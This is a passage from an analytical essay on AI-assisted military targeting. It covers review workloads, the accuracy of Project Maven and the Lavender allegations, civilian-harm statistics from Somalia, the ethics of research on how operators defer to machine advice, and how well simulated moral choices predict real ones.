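That is a small number for a military that can strike 1,000 targets in a day. If 20 minutes is enough for a review, the United States could properly review every target twice, and a shortage of time hardly justifies skipping those reviews. But 20 minutes may be enough only to read the file and compare two images. If a reviewer needs four hours to find new pictures, search local sources and question the original classification, reviewing every target twice takes 8,000 person-hours, and finishing in the same four days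 would require about 167 people.

The Pentagon may struggle to fill targeting jobs. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the jobs. He still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

The cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team increase the time it needs to review targets. Reviewing 1,000 targets once, at 20 minutes each, takes 333 hours. Working 12-hour days, ten people could finish in about three days, but one person would need 28.

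Software reduces the time needed to propose and plan strikes much more than the time a person needs to check them. In remarks included in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed in March that 50 to 100 people had spent six months on planning work for about 1,000 targets before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that one person had since done this work for twice as many in two weeks. Working 12 hours a day, that person would have had about five minutes for each target.

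Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he presumably didn't mean that one person had also done all the intelligence and legal checks. But if his claim is roughly right, planning 2,000 strikes now takes 168 hours, while two 20-minute reviews of each strike would take 1,333. A commander who wants to go faster would therefore save much more time by cutting review than by speeding up planning further.

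Staff could use the review time better. If software compared every target with public maps and recent satellite images and flagged 50 of the 1,000 for closer attention, staff could spend four hours on each of those and 20 minutes on each of the other 950. That would take about 517 hours, less than two short reviews of every target, but it would work only if the software flagged the right 50. The second reviewer could also start from a current image without seeing the database label, which would take no extra time and would make the two judgments more independent.

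### Twenty seconds a name

The best-known allegations about Israel's use of AI in Gaza describe a much shorter review. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources, anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising an attack, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They said the military did this even though it knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

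The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about both what the software was and what people did with its output. Much the same software could help an analyst investigate a suspect or produce a list that an officer approves in seconds.

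If the figures are right, one 20-second look at each of the 37,000 names would take about 206 person-hours, and two 20-minute reviews of each would take almost 25,000. The short look would catch very few mistakes. Suppose 100 names in 1,000 are wrong, and ten of those belong to women. Checking only that each target is a man would remove the ten women and leave 90 wrong names among 990, so the error rate would fall only from 10 to 9.1 per cent. The check would miss a man listed by mistake because he shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone.

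Multiplying the 37,000 people on the list by the 10 per cent error rate does not give the number of wrongful deaths, because Israel did not necessarily attack everyone listed and the error rate depends on who counts as a militant. The rate also leaves out bystanders. A strike on a correctly identified militant can still be unlawful if he is at home with his family.

Abraham's sources had direct experience, but nobody outside the military can check how typical it was. The strongest evidence would be the system's own logs, which might record when an officer opened and approved each file. In the Israeli experiments described earlier, personnel were warier of software than of human officers. This doesn't refute the allegation, because those participants weren't working through thousands of names in the middle of a war.

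### How well Maven recognises objects

Figures on the accuracy of deployed targeting software are rare. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent.

These figures are about recognizing objects in images, so they don't explain Minab, where the planners started from a fixed site in a database. They may also be out of date. Katrina Manson, the author of a book about Project Maven, told Democracy Now! that in an early test Microsoft found it too hard to distinguish finer categories and had its algorithm label only people and vehicles. An algorithm with only those two labels can't tell a fighter from a child. She said the software improved markedly when the United States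 began helping Ukraine find Russian equipment in 2022.

If the 2024 figures still held, a drone analyst should usually prefer their own judgment. Imagine a choice between two labels, with the analyst right 84 per cent of the time, the software right 60 per cent, and their errors unrelated. When the two disagree, the probability that the analyst is right is

(0.84 × 0.40) / (0.84 × 0.40 + 0.16 × 0.60) = 0.78.

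An analyst who deferred in two-thirds of disagreements, as the online participants did in the drone experiment, would abandon many correct identifications. The analyst's accuracy would presumably fall in bad weather as well, but the published data don't include that figure.

The software's stated confidence may not show how often it is right. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its stated confidence was 90 per cent. A general attributed the errors to the wrong training data. An officer who read that 90 per cent as the probability of a real target would have approved strikes that the threshold model clearly rules out.

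### Maven in Syria and Somalia

A correct detection can also contribute to civilian deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

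Shabibi wrote the article for Airwars, an organisation that records civilian harm, and relies on Manson's book for Maven's role. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle. Without Maven, the Americans might never have noticed it. A person then had to decide, during a raid and with most of the surveillance aimed elsewhere, whether the passengers were a threat.

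A single strike can't show whether Maven raised or lowered the number of civilian deaths overall. Shabibi therefore looks at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm. The counts attributed to Airwars for the two years before and the two years after are:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, at least | 25 | 79 |
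| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than before. The higher rate accounts for the other 19 deaths.

The rate rose by about a third, but with so few deaths, the rise could be chance. If each death were an independent event, the true change could be anything from a fall of about 15 per cent to a doubling. The actual uncertainty is wider, because one missile can kill a whole family, so the deaths are not independent. The counts also depend on what people in Somalia were able to report.

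American rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time as the software. In March 2017, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, so commanders there no longer had to be nearly certain that a strike would kill no civilians. We would expect looser rules to lead to more strikes and more deaths per strike, and the table shows both. Oversight may also have been weak. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

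About nine months of the "before" period already fell under the looser rules. Comparing those months with the ones just after Maven's arrival would remove part of the problem, but it would leave very few strikes to compare. The military also still keeps secret which strikes Maven aided, so the "after" figures may include many that did not involve the software.

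## What may researchers do to people when they study decisions to kill?

In Somalia, the Maven software arrived within a year of looser rules for strikes, so nobody can separate their effects. A randomised experiment could separate them. For each proposed strike, an army would toss a coin to decide whether its staff could use the software, then compare the number of civilians killed in the two groups of strikes. Because the looser rules would apply equally to both groups, any difference that remained after enough strikes would be due to the software.

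No researcher may run the coin-toss experiment, because the people who could die in it have not agreed to take part. Nobody can ask them without revealing the target, and they can't withdraw. The Department of the Air Force's *Protection of Human Subjects and Adherence to Ethical Standards* (2024) reprints the Pentagon's Instruction 3216.02, which governs US military research on people. The instruction commits the armed forces to the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report: respect for persons, beneficence (roughly, doing good and avoiding harm) and justice. In the experiment, a family living next to a target would bear the risk, while the benefit would go to the army and perhaps to civilians in some later war.

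A commander might reply that the strikes will happen anyway, and that if nobody knows whether the software saves lives or leads to more deaths, tossing a coin to decide when to use it makes no family worse off on average. Doctors use a similar argument to justify medical trials, but their patients are ill, may gain from the treatment and can refuse it. Even when people consent, the same instruction bars the Pentagon from testing chemical or biological agents on them, with some exceptions for protective or other peaceful purposes.

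Researchers can learn something from real strikes without deciding who is exposed to them. They can run new software on the same intelligence the staff use, hide its output from the staff, and compare the two lists of targets afterwards. They can also draw a random sample of approved targets and investigate each one thoroughly to estimate how many were mistakes. Anyone who finds a mistake before the missile is launched has to report it, even if doing so compromises the data.

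### Deceiving people about the machine

Nobody dies in a simulated strike, so an ethics board has to protect the participants. Researchers could mislead them about the stakes or about the machine.

Researchers could mislead participants about the stakes by staging a fake live video feed and letting them believe that their click would launch a real missile. This would avoid much of the doubt about whether simulated choices predict real ones, but it would leave some participants believing that they had killed a family. Even if researchers corrected that belief an hour later, those participants would still know that they had been willing to do it. No ethics board should accept such an experiment, and none of the experiments described so far tried it.

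Holbrook and colleagues told participants that the strikes were simulated but misled them about the robot. It turned towards the aerial photographs as if examining them, although it could not process images, and said that its software was separate from the software that displayed them. Its answers were random, but participants took them for an independent assessment, as the researchers intended.

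The researchers didn't tell participants that the robot's answers were random because they wanted to know what people do when they can't tell how good a machine is. But participants had consented to work with a robot that gave its own opinion, and no robot in the experiment had one. Although they had been correctly informed about the photographs and the missiles before they consented, they had been misled about what the experiment was testing.

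A more honest design was possible. The team could have written a program that watched the same series of photographs and remembered the symbols imperfectly, then told participants truthfully that they would have to judge its accuracy for themselves. Suppose the program is right 60 per cent of the time, the participant is right 65 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in

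0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.60 = 0.47

of the trials, or between five and six times in 12. Holbrook and colleagues scripted six. They would have given up exact control over when the robot disagreed, and might have needed more participants to make up for it. That seems a small price for not having to lie.

The Australian team, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, came closer to this by telling their cadets before the first clip that the labels could be correct or incorrect, though not how often. The warning may have made the cadets more sceptical than they would be of a system their own army had issued. An ethics board has to decide whether that loss of realism justifies lying to participants, and the researchers should have to show that it does.

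In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues told some cadets that the algorithm had "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task, although its advice was right only half the time. This deception looks milder than having a robot pretend to study photographs, but it may do more lasting damage. The cadets will become officers, and they will have to rely on statements about testing when the Army gives them real software. A cadet who later learns that this statement was false has a reason to discount the next one, even if it is true. Kahn and colleagues mention neither a debriefing nor an ethics board's approval. That doesn't show that either was missing, since short surveys are sometimes exempt from full review, but the Pentagon's instruction requires someone other than the researchers to decide whether a study is exempt.

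### Distress and debriefing

Participants in the drone experiment saw photographs of children and strike damage at the start, and an animation of the site exploding whenever they fired. The robot also put some pressure on them. If a participant identified enemies but then withdrew, it might say, "Wait—you're disengaging when we both agree they are enemies?"

An ethics board at the University of California, Merced, approved both experiments, and participants gave their consent beforehand. The researchers thought that the task "could not be described as particularly stressful". That is probably right for most participants, but the article reports no measure of distress, and something that hardly affects most people can badly upset a few. If it had badly upset one in 200, that would have been about three of the 558 participants. In the laboratory, a research assistant met each student after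 the task and might have noticed signs of distress. No research assistant met the 423 online participants, who earned $4.50 each.

The opening photographs also need their own justification. Participants reported that they took the task seriously, but every group saw the photographs, so the experiment can't show that a written description would have worked less well. A small pilot study could settle this by giving 50 people the photographs and 50 a paragraph of text. If the photographs show real victims, they or their families also have an interest in whether the photographs are needed.

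Holbrook and colleagues want future experiments to be more realistic and more emotionally engaging, perhaps with virtual reality, and to include soldiers, police officers and emergency medical staff. Both changes would make the results more useful, but they would also expose people who are more likely to have seen real violence to a more vivid simulation of it.

After the experiment, researchers have to correct the deception and address any distress they caused. By the earlier estimate of final accuracy, the average online participant got five or six of the 12 final identifications wrong, after hearing that mistakes would kill innocent people. Researchers should tell participants that the robot's advice was random and that most people gave way to it. They should also tell anyone who thinks they did badly that the task was tested in advance to make sure it would leave people uncertain. Because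 participants agreed to take part on the basis of a false description, they should be able to withdraw their answers once they know the truth. Holbrook and colleagues report that they debriefed everyone, but they do not describe in their article what they told participants.

A debriefing for soldiers should also explain that the researchers chose the error rate for the experiment and that it does not describe any real product. It should tell them where to find the product's actual error rate. The labels that many of the Australian cadets came to distrust imitated the display of a commercial product, Athena AI, but the researchers had made them wrong half of the time. A cadet who left thinking that such software is wrong that often might one day ignore a correct warning that a building is a school.

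### Consent in the ranks

A soldier who turns down an officer's request to join a study may wonder whether refusing will count against them at the next promotion board. US rules therefore try to keep superiors out of the recruitment of soldiers for research. Instruction 3216.02 covers military personnel in its section on additional protections, along with prisoners and children. Soldiers can judge risks for themselves, but like prisoners they live under the authority of people whose wishes they can't easily ignore.

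Kahn and colleagues recruited their cadets through a compulsory course in international relations. The course director emailed all 529 cadets on the course to ask for volunteers, and offered bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of the points available for a survey that took about 12 minutes. 236 cadets completed it.

The reward was too small to induce anyone to consent, and 293 cadets went without it. Far more would have taken part if they had felt unable to refuse. A bigger concern is that the email came from the director, who runs a course the cadets have to pass. Someone on the staff probably had to know who had finished the survey in order to award the points. Cadets therefore probably could not decline privately, and some may have taken part to make a good impression or avoid a bad one. This doesn't show that the director pressured anyone, but a researcher from outside the academy could easily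 have sent the email, offered the same point for another 12-minute task, and given the staff a single list of everyone who had earned it.

Letting people decline to take part can make a study's sample less representative. Kahn and colleagues recruited from a compulsory course, which gave them a representative list of cadets to invite, but fewer than half agreed, so the participants may not be the representative cross-section that the researchers argue they are. The volunteers may have been more interested in AI or more conscientious than the other cadets. They followed wrong advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of the trials where the algorithm was wrong, compared with 18.2 per cent for the public. If the 293 cadets who did not take part would have followed wrong advice as often as the public, the rate for all 529 would be about 14 per cent. Ordering cadets to take part would remove this uncertainty,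 but the study would then lack their consent.

At the Australian Defence Force Academy, the researchers circulated information about the study within the cadets' divisions and asked for volunteers. The ethics committee of the Departments of Defence and Veterans' Affairs approved the procedures, and training staff supported the cadets throughout. This recruitment is better documented than West Point's, but it has some of the same difficulty. Two contributors to the study teach military ethics at the academy, and 40 of the 81 cadets had completed the introductory ethics course there, so some cadets may have been deciding whether to shoot unarmed people in an experiment run by their own teachers. The support from training staff is also a problem if those staff write reports on the cadets.

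### People who have done it for real

Four of the Australian cadets had combat experience. Researchers who follow the advice to recruit experienced personnel will have many more participants with combat experience, including drone crews who have watched people die on a screen much like the one in the experiment.

Under US rules, a study is minimal risk if its dangers do not exceed those of ordinary life. Pennington Biomedical Research Center (2021), in its policy on research funded by the Pentagon, explains that ordinary life here does not include the dangers that soldiers face on duty. An ethics board therefore cannot treat a simulated strike as minimal risk just because the participant's job is more dangerous. Suppose a simulation gives one participant in 100 lasting nightmares, and a year of real strikes gives them to ten in 100. A soldier who takes part faces the first risk on top of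 the second, and may already be close to the limit of what they can bear.

The published experiments offer little guidance on how people with combat experience react, because none of the three teams recruited participants for that experience or reports measuring distress. Until there is evidence, cautious researchers would describe the scenarios to soldiers beforehand, let them skip any scenario without giving a reason, and let them talk to a clinician who doesn't report to their commander. They would also contact the soldiers some weeks later, since the worst distress may come after they have gone home.

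Treatment can be hard to get once a person is no longer in a study. Under the Department of the Air Force's rules, people injured in its research can use military medical facilities where there is space, but normally only while they are still taking part, and the department pays no compensation for such injuries. Serving soldiers already have military health care, but a veteran or a contractor might not, and should know about these limits before agreeing to take part.

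Keeping participants' results confidential matters as much as treating them well. In one round of the Australian experiment, only one of the 27 cadets had combat experience. The researchers did not publish results by combat experience, but if they had, anyone who knew that cadet could have worked out how he or she had shot.

Participants may also talk about real killings. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an Australian inquiry that in 2020 reported credible evidence that 25 military personnel had been involved in the unlawful killing of 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. A soldier who took part in something similar, or saw it, might mention it after a simulated strike. US military researchers can apply for a certificate of confidentiality, which prevents them from disclosing a participant's name or identifiable data in court or to people outside the research. The consent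 form has to list the certificate's exceptions, such as when the participant is a serious threat to someone. The safest course is to ask nothing about real strikes, and to explain the limits of confidentiality before the participant discloses anything.

### What never reaches an ethics board

These protections apply only if the activity is classed as research on human subjects. Instruction 3216.02 excludes any "authorized operational activity", which means work done "solely in support of the DoD mission" to give the armed forces the information they need to deter war and protect the country. The Secretary of Defense or the head of a defence organisation must approve such work, but can delegate the approval. The instruction also excludes operational test and evaluation (the field testing of equipment), and evaluations of a programme if only the officials who run or oversee the programme will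 use the results.

There are good reasons for these exclusions. A commander who tries a new shift pattern or a new radio should not have to wait for an ethics board, and soldiers can't insist on written consent for every change in how they work. But the exclusions become harder to defend when the new equipment chooses people to kill.

Suppose a headquarters gives new targeting software to half of its teams for three months and compares how many targets each half approves. If it shares the results only with the officials in charge of the software, it can call this a programme evaluation, and no ethics board will see the plan. If a university helps to design the comparison and publishes it, it will probably count as research. The analysts and the people near the targets face the same risks in both cases. The headquarters therefore avoids scrutiny by keeping its results private, although publishing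 them would allow other armed forces to avoid its mistakes.

The Department of the Air Force has closed part of this gap. It holds that research on people aims at knowledge that applies more generally, and so can't be "solely" in support of the mission. An Air Force unit that wants to produce such knowledge therefore can't avoid review by calling its study operational. But this reading doesn't bind the Army or the Navy, and it leaves the exclusions for field tests and programme evaluations in place. The department also requires its researchers to explain how any study that involves AI meets the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, but this requirement, too, applies only to research.

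Even a full review would do little to protect the people on the ground. The rules protect human subjects, and in a trial of targeting software the subjects are the analysts whose decisions the researchers record. A board could check that every analyst had consented and that their data were secure, then approve the trial without discussing a family living next to the target. That family has to rely on the law of war and the officers who apply it. The Pentagon's civilian-harm teams would be the obvious choice to represent civilians when a command plans such a trial, but only one person was left to do this at Central Command.

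Ethics boards could not make live trials of targeting software safe even if the exclusions were removed. A better rule would treat the first use of new software in real strikes as a change in how the army takes precautions. Before the trial, someone outside the programme would have to approve a limit on what the software may be used for, a way to count its mistakes, and the number of mistakes at which the trial ends.

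### Who uses the results?

An army can use research on wrong advice to protect civilians or to get its officers to approve strikes faster, and it may want to do both. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the Australian military supports research into AI to improve decisions, reduce the risks to its personnel and, ultimately, increase combat power.

Some findings would be easy to misuse. In the drone experiment, participants changed their answer slightly more often for a machine that spoke, so a manufacturer could give its software a voice to sway operators. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also discuss "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine because sharing the decision makes them feel less guilty. They point out that this could protect soldiers from moral injury, so a designer who cared about the crew might present each strike as the system's choice. But if guilt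 had been making the crew check the target again, civilians would be in more danger.

A mistaken finding can do harm even if everyone means well. Kahn and colleagues reported that cadets rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but this result probably rests on a counting error. An army that believed the result might train its officers to accept more recommendations. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and officers reject 60 of the wrong ones and 90 of the 900 correct ones. If the training halves both kinds of rejection, the officers will accept 45 more correct recommendations but also 30 more wrong ones.

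| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations approved | 850 | 925 |
| Correct ones approved | 810 | 855 |
| Wrong ones approved | 40 | 70 |

Approvals would rise from 85 to 92.5 per cent, adding 45 sound strikes and 30 mistaken ones. The army would see the higher approval rate and might think it had overcome algorithm aversion.

Refusing to do such research also harms people. The US Army knew from its own tests that the Patriot missile system sometimes misclassified targets, but it did not study how crews would cope with this or teach them about it, and three aircrew died. Armed forces today have bought targeting software without waiting for psychologists to approve it. If the experiments stopped, officers would still accept or reject the software's recommendations, but nobody would know which mistakes they miss.

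Better rules can't replace such studies either, because people sometimes break rules they know. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recall a British marine who shot a badly wounded Taliban prisoner in 2011 and told his comrades that he had just broken the Geneva Convention. Ethicists have mostly studied what people ought to do, but finding out why people act against what they know requires studying how they behave.

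The case for doing the research is stronger than the case against it, as long as armies will use the software anyway. It weakens when a study allows an army to adopt a system, for example if a ministry has promised to field it once an experiment shows that soldiers accept its advice. Researchers can't control what others do with their results, but they can measure success by counting mistaken strikes and wrongly rejected warnings instead of acceptance. They can also publish their data, as Holbrook and colleagues did, so that others can find errors before an army uses the findings to train people. Others may not get that chance if a sponsor insists on seeing the results before deciding whether to release them.

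### A protocol before an ethics board

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a compulsory wait helps drone analysts catch software mistakes. It plans to recruit 120 serving Air Force analysts, half of whom have worked on real strikes in the past two years. Each will judge 40 simulated strikes that a program has recommended, eight of them wrongly. Half the analysts, chosen at random, can approve a strike at once, and the rest must wait 60 seconds. In the draft protocol, squadron commanders invite the analysts at a morning briefing, the researchers describe the software as "highly accurate", and the session opens with photographs of dead children.

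The board first asks whether the study is research, because an officer in the sponsor's office has suggested calling it a programme evaluation. The team intends to publish and hopes that other armed forces will use the results. Under the Air Force's interpretation, that makes the study research, so the board keeps the case.

The board then asks whether the study is large enough to justify the discomfort it may cause. With 60 analysts in each group and eight mistakes per analyst, each group will have 480 chances to catch a mistake. If these were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about six percentage points. But an analyst who trusts the program will tend to miss several mistakes, so ten points is more realistic. The study could therefore detect a rise in the share of mistakes caught from 50 to 65 per cent, but could easily miss a rise to 55. The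 team answers that commanders would not accept an extra minute per target for a gain of five points. One member of the board thinks they should, but agrees the study can go ahead.

Recruitment has to change. The commanders may allow the study on their bases, but a researcher will write to each analyst individually, and nobody in the squadron will learn who accepted. An analyst's two-hour absence on an ordinary workday would reveal that they were taking part, so the team offers to hold the sessions during a training day, when half of the squadron is away from its desks for other reasons.

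The board sees no need for the deception. The researchers can truthfully tell analysts that the program is right in about four out of five of these cases. The researchers object that analysts will then look for the eight mistakes. But the question is whether a minute's wait helps people who know their software is fallible, as any analyst who uses such software at work should.

The team must also remove the photographs, because analysts who have worked on real strikes already know what a missile does. The team may describe the consequences in writing, and it has to list the kinds of scenario on the consent form so that someone who was involved in a strike on a wedding can decline without explaining why.

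For the 60 analysts with recent experience, the board requires a research monitor, a person independent of the team who watches over participants. Florida Atlantic University's guidance on military research (2022) gives monitors powers including interviewing participants, removing individuals and stopping the whole study. A clinician from outside the squadron will be available on the day and will call each participant after a week and again after three months, although the team had budgeted for only one call. The team also had no plan for an analyst who breaks off and begins to describe a real strike, so the board requires one and moves the paragraph on the limits of confidentiality from the last page of the consent form to the first.

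The sponsor wants the team to report how quickly analysts approve strikes. The board allows this as long as the report also gives how many mistaken strikes they approved and how many sound ones they rejected, and the sponsor can't block publication. The sponsor may remove classified details, but not unwelcome results.

The last page of the protocol proposes a second phase. If the wait seems to help, the team would like to introduce it for real strikes on alternate days and compare the number of civilians killed. The board refuses without a vote and instead offers the team closed cases, with names and places removed, in which investigators have since established who was in the building. It also asks the team to make sure no analyst gets a case from their own squadron.

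## How well do simulated choices predict real ones?

An analyst in a simulation knows that approving a strike will kill nobody. Researchers can't reproduce the real stakes, but psychologists have compared what people say they would do with what they actually do when the harm is smaller, such as a painful electric shock. Although none of these comparisons involves drones or targeting software, they show how much, and in which direction, people's choices can change when someone might get hurt.

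### Five mice or one

Many of these studies adapt the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice instead. In the experiment, 192 students each saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the one mouse instead. The machine never delivered a shock, but the students didn't know that. Another 83 students read a description of the choice and said what they would do.

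Of the students who read about the mice, 34 per cent said they would not press the button, while 16 per cent of those who faced real mice did not press it. If strike simulations have the same bias, officers who believe a strike prevents a greater harm will approve it more often in war than in a simulation.

The result may not carry over to drone strikes. The students were told exactly what each choice would do, while a commander has to guess who is in the building and what the launcher will do if it escapes. On average, the students also said they had been 55 per cent sure that no shock would come, though hindsight may have raised this figure because they gave it in a debriefing where they also learned the truth. The direction of the result may also depend on the kind of harm. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point to an opposite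 result when the harm was children losing meals.

It is also unclear what changed in the students' minds. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, a critique of theories of moral judgment, suggests that people may weigh the options in the same way but need less reason to act. In the threshold model of a strike, the threshold would be lower, but the values placed on the target and the bystanders would stay the same. Researchers could correct for this shift if it were constant, but nobody has measured it for strikes.

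Bostyn and his co-authors also tested whether a person's written answers predict what that person will do. Students rated ten written dilemmas on a five-point scale. Among those who only read about the mice, each extra point of approval for sacrificing the few multiplied the odds of saying they would press the button by 2.14. Among those who faced real mice, each extra point multiplied the odds of pressing it by 1.35, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that hypothetical answers do not predict real behaviour.

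Their figures don't support such a firm conclusion. The margin of error around 1.35 runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes 2.14. More students faced the real mice, but only about 31 of them refused to press, compared with about 28 in the smaller group, so the larger group was hardly more informative.

A newer experiment, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, gave 794 participants a choice between letting two people receive a real shock and redirecting it to a third. All three were working with the researchers. Written answers predicted these choices "moderately", according to the paper's abstract. Bostyn, in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, calls the connection "only very modest". One written dilemma was whether a general should bomb a terrorist hideout when the bombs would also hit a kindergarten. An air force that chose its analysts by their answers to such dilemmas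 would learn little about how any one of them would act.

Simulated choices may predict real ones weakly in part because of how studies measure them. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes the evidence on prediction as mixed and notes that many studies observed each person only once. One choice is a poor guide to a person's general tendency. A simulation that has each analyst judge 40 strikes should predict real choices better.

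Participants in the newer experiment faced the same choice twice, the second time after watching the shocks from their first decision. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more fairly. Bostyn writes that the first decision did not predict the second, which is consistent with that switching rate. If 79 per cent of people pick a particular option in each round, about a third will switch even when their two choices are unrelated (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33).

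Fairness between victims may matter less in war, but a strike cell (the team that prepares and approves attacks) also makes its decisions one after another. A crew may be more cautious after killing a family, or less cautious after letting a launcher escape. An experiment that never shows people the results of their choices can't detect either effect.

### Money for someone else's pain

In *What we say and what we do*, FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012) had people choose between keeping money and reducing another person's pain. Each participant was given £20 and, in each of 20 rounds, could spend up to £1 to weaken or stop an electric shock to someone they had just met. They could keep whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. After each decision they saw the other person's hand react on video, which was actually prerecorded.

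The 20 people who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people read a short description and said they would keep £1.53 on average. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the pain was real.

The researchers then tested more detailed versions of the imaginary task. In the most detailed one, 15 people met the other participant, felt a sample shock and worked through all 20 rounds, but knew that the money and the later shocks were imaginary. They kept about as much as the people with real money. The groups were so small that the researchers could have missed a difference of around £3, but that is far less than the original gap of £11.

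Much of that gap therefore seems to come from how the researchers presented the choice, not from whether anyone got hurt. The short description asked for one decision about the whole £20, which makes selfishness obvious, while the full task split the money across 20 small decisions. This is encouraging for strike simulations that copy the software, files and sequence of work, but it gives less reason to trust questionnaires, such as the one in which officers named an acceptable number of civilian deaths.

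The analogy doesn't hold for motive, because nobody pays an officer for each strike. But an officer may still have a personal stake, such as a commander's approval or a friend in a unit under fire. Written scenarios may understate the influence of these motives, as they understated the influence of money.

Emotion may also make real choices differ from imagined ones. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* found that people's views on who should act in a game show reversed when the researchers staged a small version instead of describing it. The paper suggests that people who are calm mispredict what they will do when they are emotional. It also cites an experiment in which emotional people took more risks and used information less well. If the same is true in a strike cell, calm volunteers will check a target more carefully than officers under attack.

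### Trolleys in virtual reality

Researchers can use virtual reality to simulate deadly situations that they could never create in real life. In *Virtual Morality*, Francis, Howard and colleagues (2016) put 20 people on a virtual footbridge beside a large man, with a trolley heading for five others. Participants had ten seconds to push the man into its path with a joystick, and 70 per cent did. Of another 20 who read the same dilemma, 20 per cent called pushing acceptable and 10 per cent said they would do it.

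*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers and includes several such comparisons. The table shows the share of people who sacrificed one person in virtual reality and the share who endorsed doing so in writing.

| Dilemma | Participants | Virtual reality | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a man | 40 | 70% | 20% |
| Push a man | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Push a man | 107 | 43% | 31% |
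| Divert the trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Divert the trolley | 60 | 82% | 77% |

Firing a missile from a console is physically more like diverting a trolley than pushing a man, and the differences are smaller in the diverting case. In a larger 2012 study by Navarrete and colleagues, which the review also covers, 293 people faced a virtual trolley. About 90 per cent saved the five when they had to divert it, and 88 per cent did so when they only had to leave it alone. Having to act did not put people off, so a simulation that makes the operator press "approve" may give much the same result as one that makes them press "stop". But the choice was simple and everyone could see the victims, whereas under management by exception the harder problem is noticing that there is anything to stop.

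The virtual-reality experiments also involve no real deaths, so they compare one simulation with another. In the footbridge version, a voice told people they could save the five by pushing the man, which may have encouraged some of them to do it. In an early pilot study in the review, 89 per cent of people chose to save the larger group in an immersive scene, compared with 67 per cent at a desktop computer. The desktop version may be closer to a drone crew's work, because the crew also sees its target on a screen.

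### From the laboratory to the strike cell

These studies suggest that written scenarios understate people's willingness to cause harm, at least in some settings. But none of them included a machine adviser, so they can't show whether officers accept more of a computer's mistakes in war than in a laboratory. That depends on other differences between the two, some of which would lead officers to accept more mistakes and others fewer.

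Holbrook and colleagues write that they did not intend their drone task to model how armed forces identify targets. Their participants worked alone, whereas several analysts, officers and lawyers usually review a real target. Suppose three reviewers would each accept half of the software's mistakes, and any of them can stop a strike. If they judge independently, 12.5 per cent of the mistakes (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) get through. If they all rely on the same wrong record, as the staff who reviewed the school in Minab may have done, 50 per cent could get through. Experiments on lone operators therefore probably overstate how many mistakes a team with independent evidence would pass. Colleagues can also influence each other. In driving simulations that Pucci and Gagliardi cover, people became more willing to minimise total harm when others did so.

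Students in an experiment face no inquiry if they hit the wrong building. Accountability might make officers check more carefully, and experiments would then overstate how often officers accept bad advice. But the surveys about the drone pilot and the child suggest that fear of blame can also push an officer to approve a strike. It's unclear from the evidence which effect is stronger. FeldmanHall and her co-authors found no significant link between feeling watched and keeping money, but they had answers from only 15 people.

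The drone experiment gave participants no feedback, which is realistic for many strikes. Where operators do learn the results, the effect on their trust should depend on how often the machine is right. Feedback would probably have reduced trust in the random robot, as seeing mistakes did for many of the Australian cadets, but it would build trust in a program that is nearly always right.

People probably defer too much on unfamiliar tasks because they have little reason to trust their own judgment. The aircraft experiments support this, since people with perfect practice scores changed their answers less often. Experience may make less difference to moral choices. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a footbridge study of 60 people in which professionals and lay people made similar choices, although the professionals felt less arousal and regret. Long experience with one system can also produce complacency,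 as it did with Patriot.

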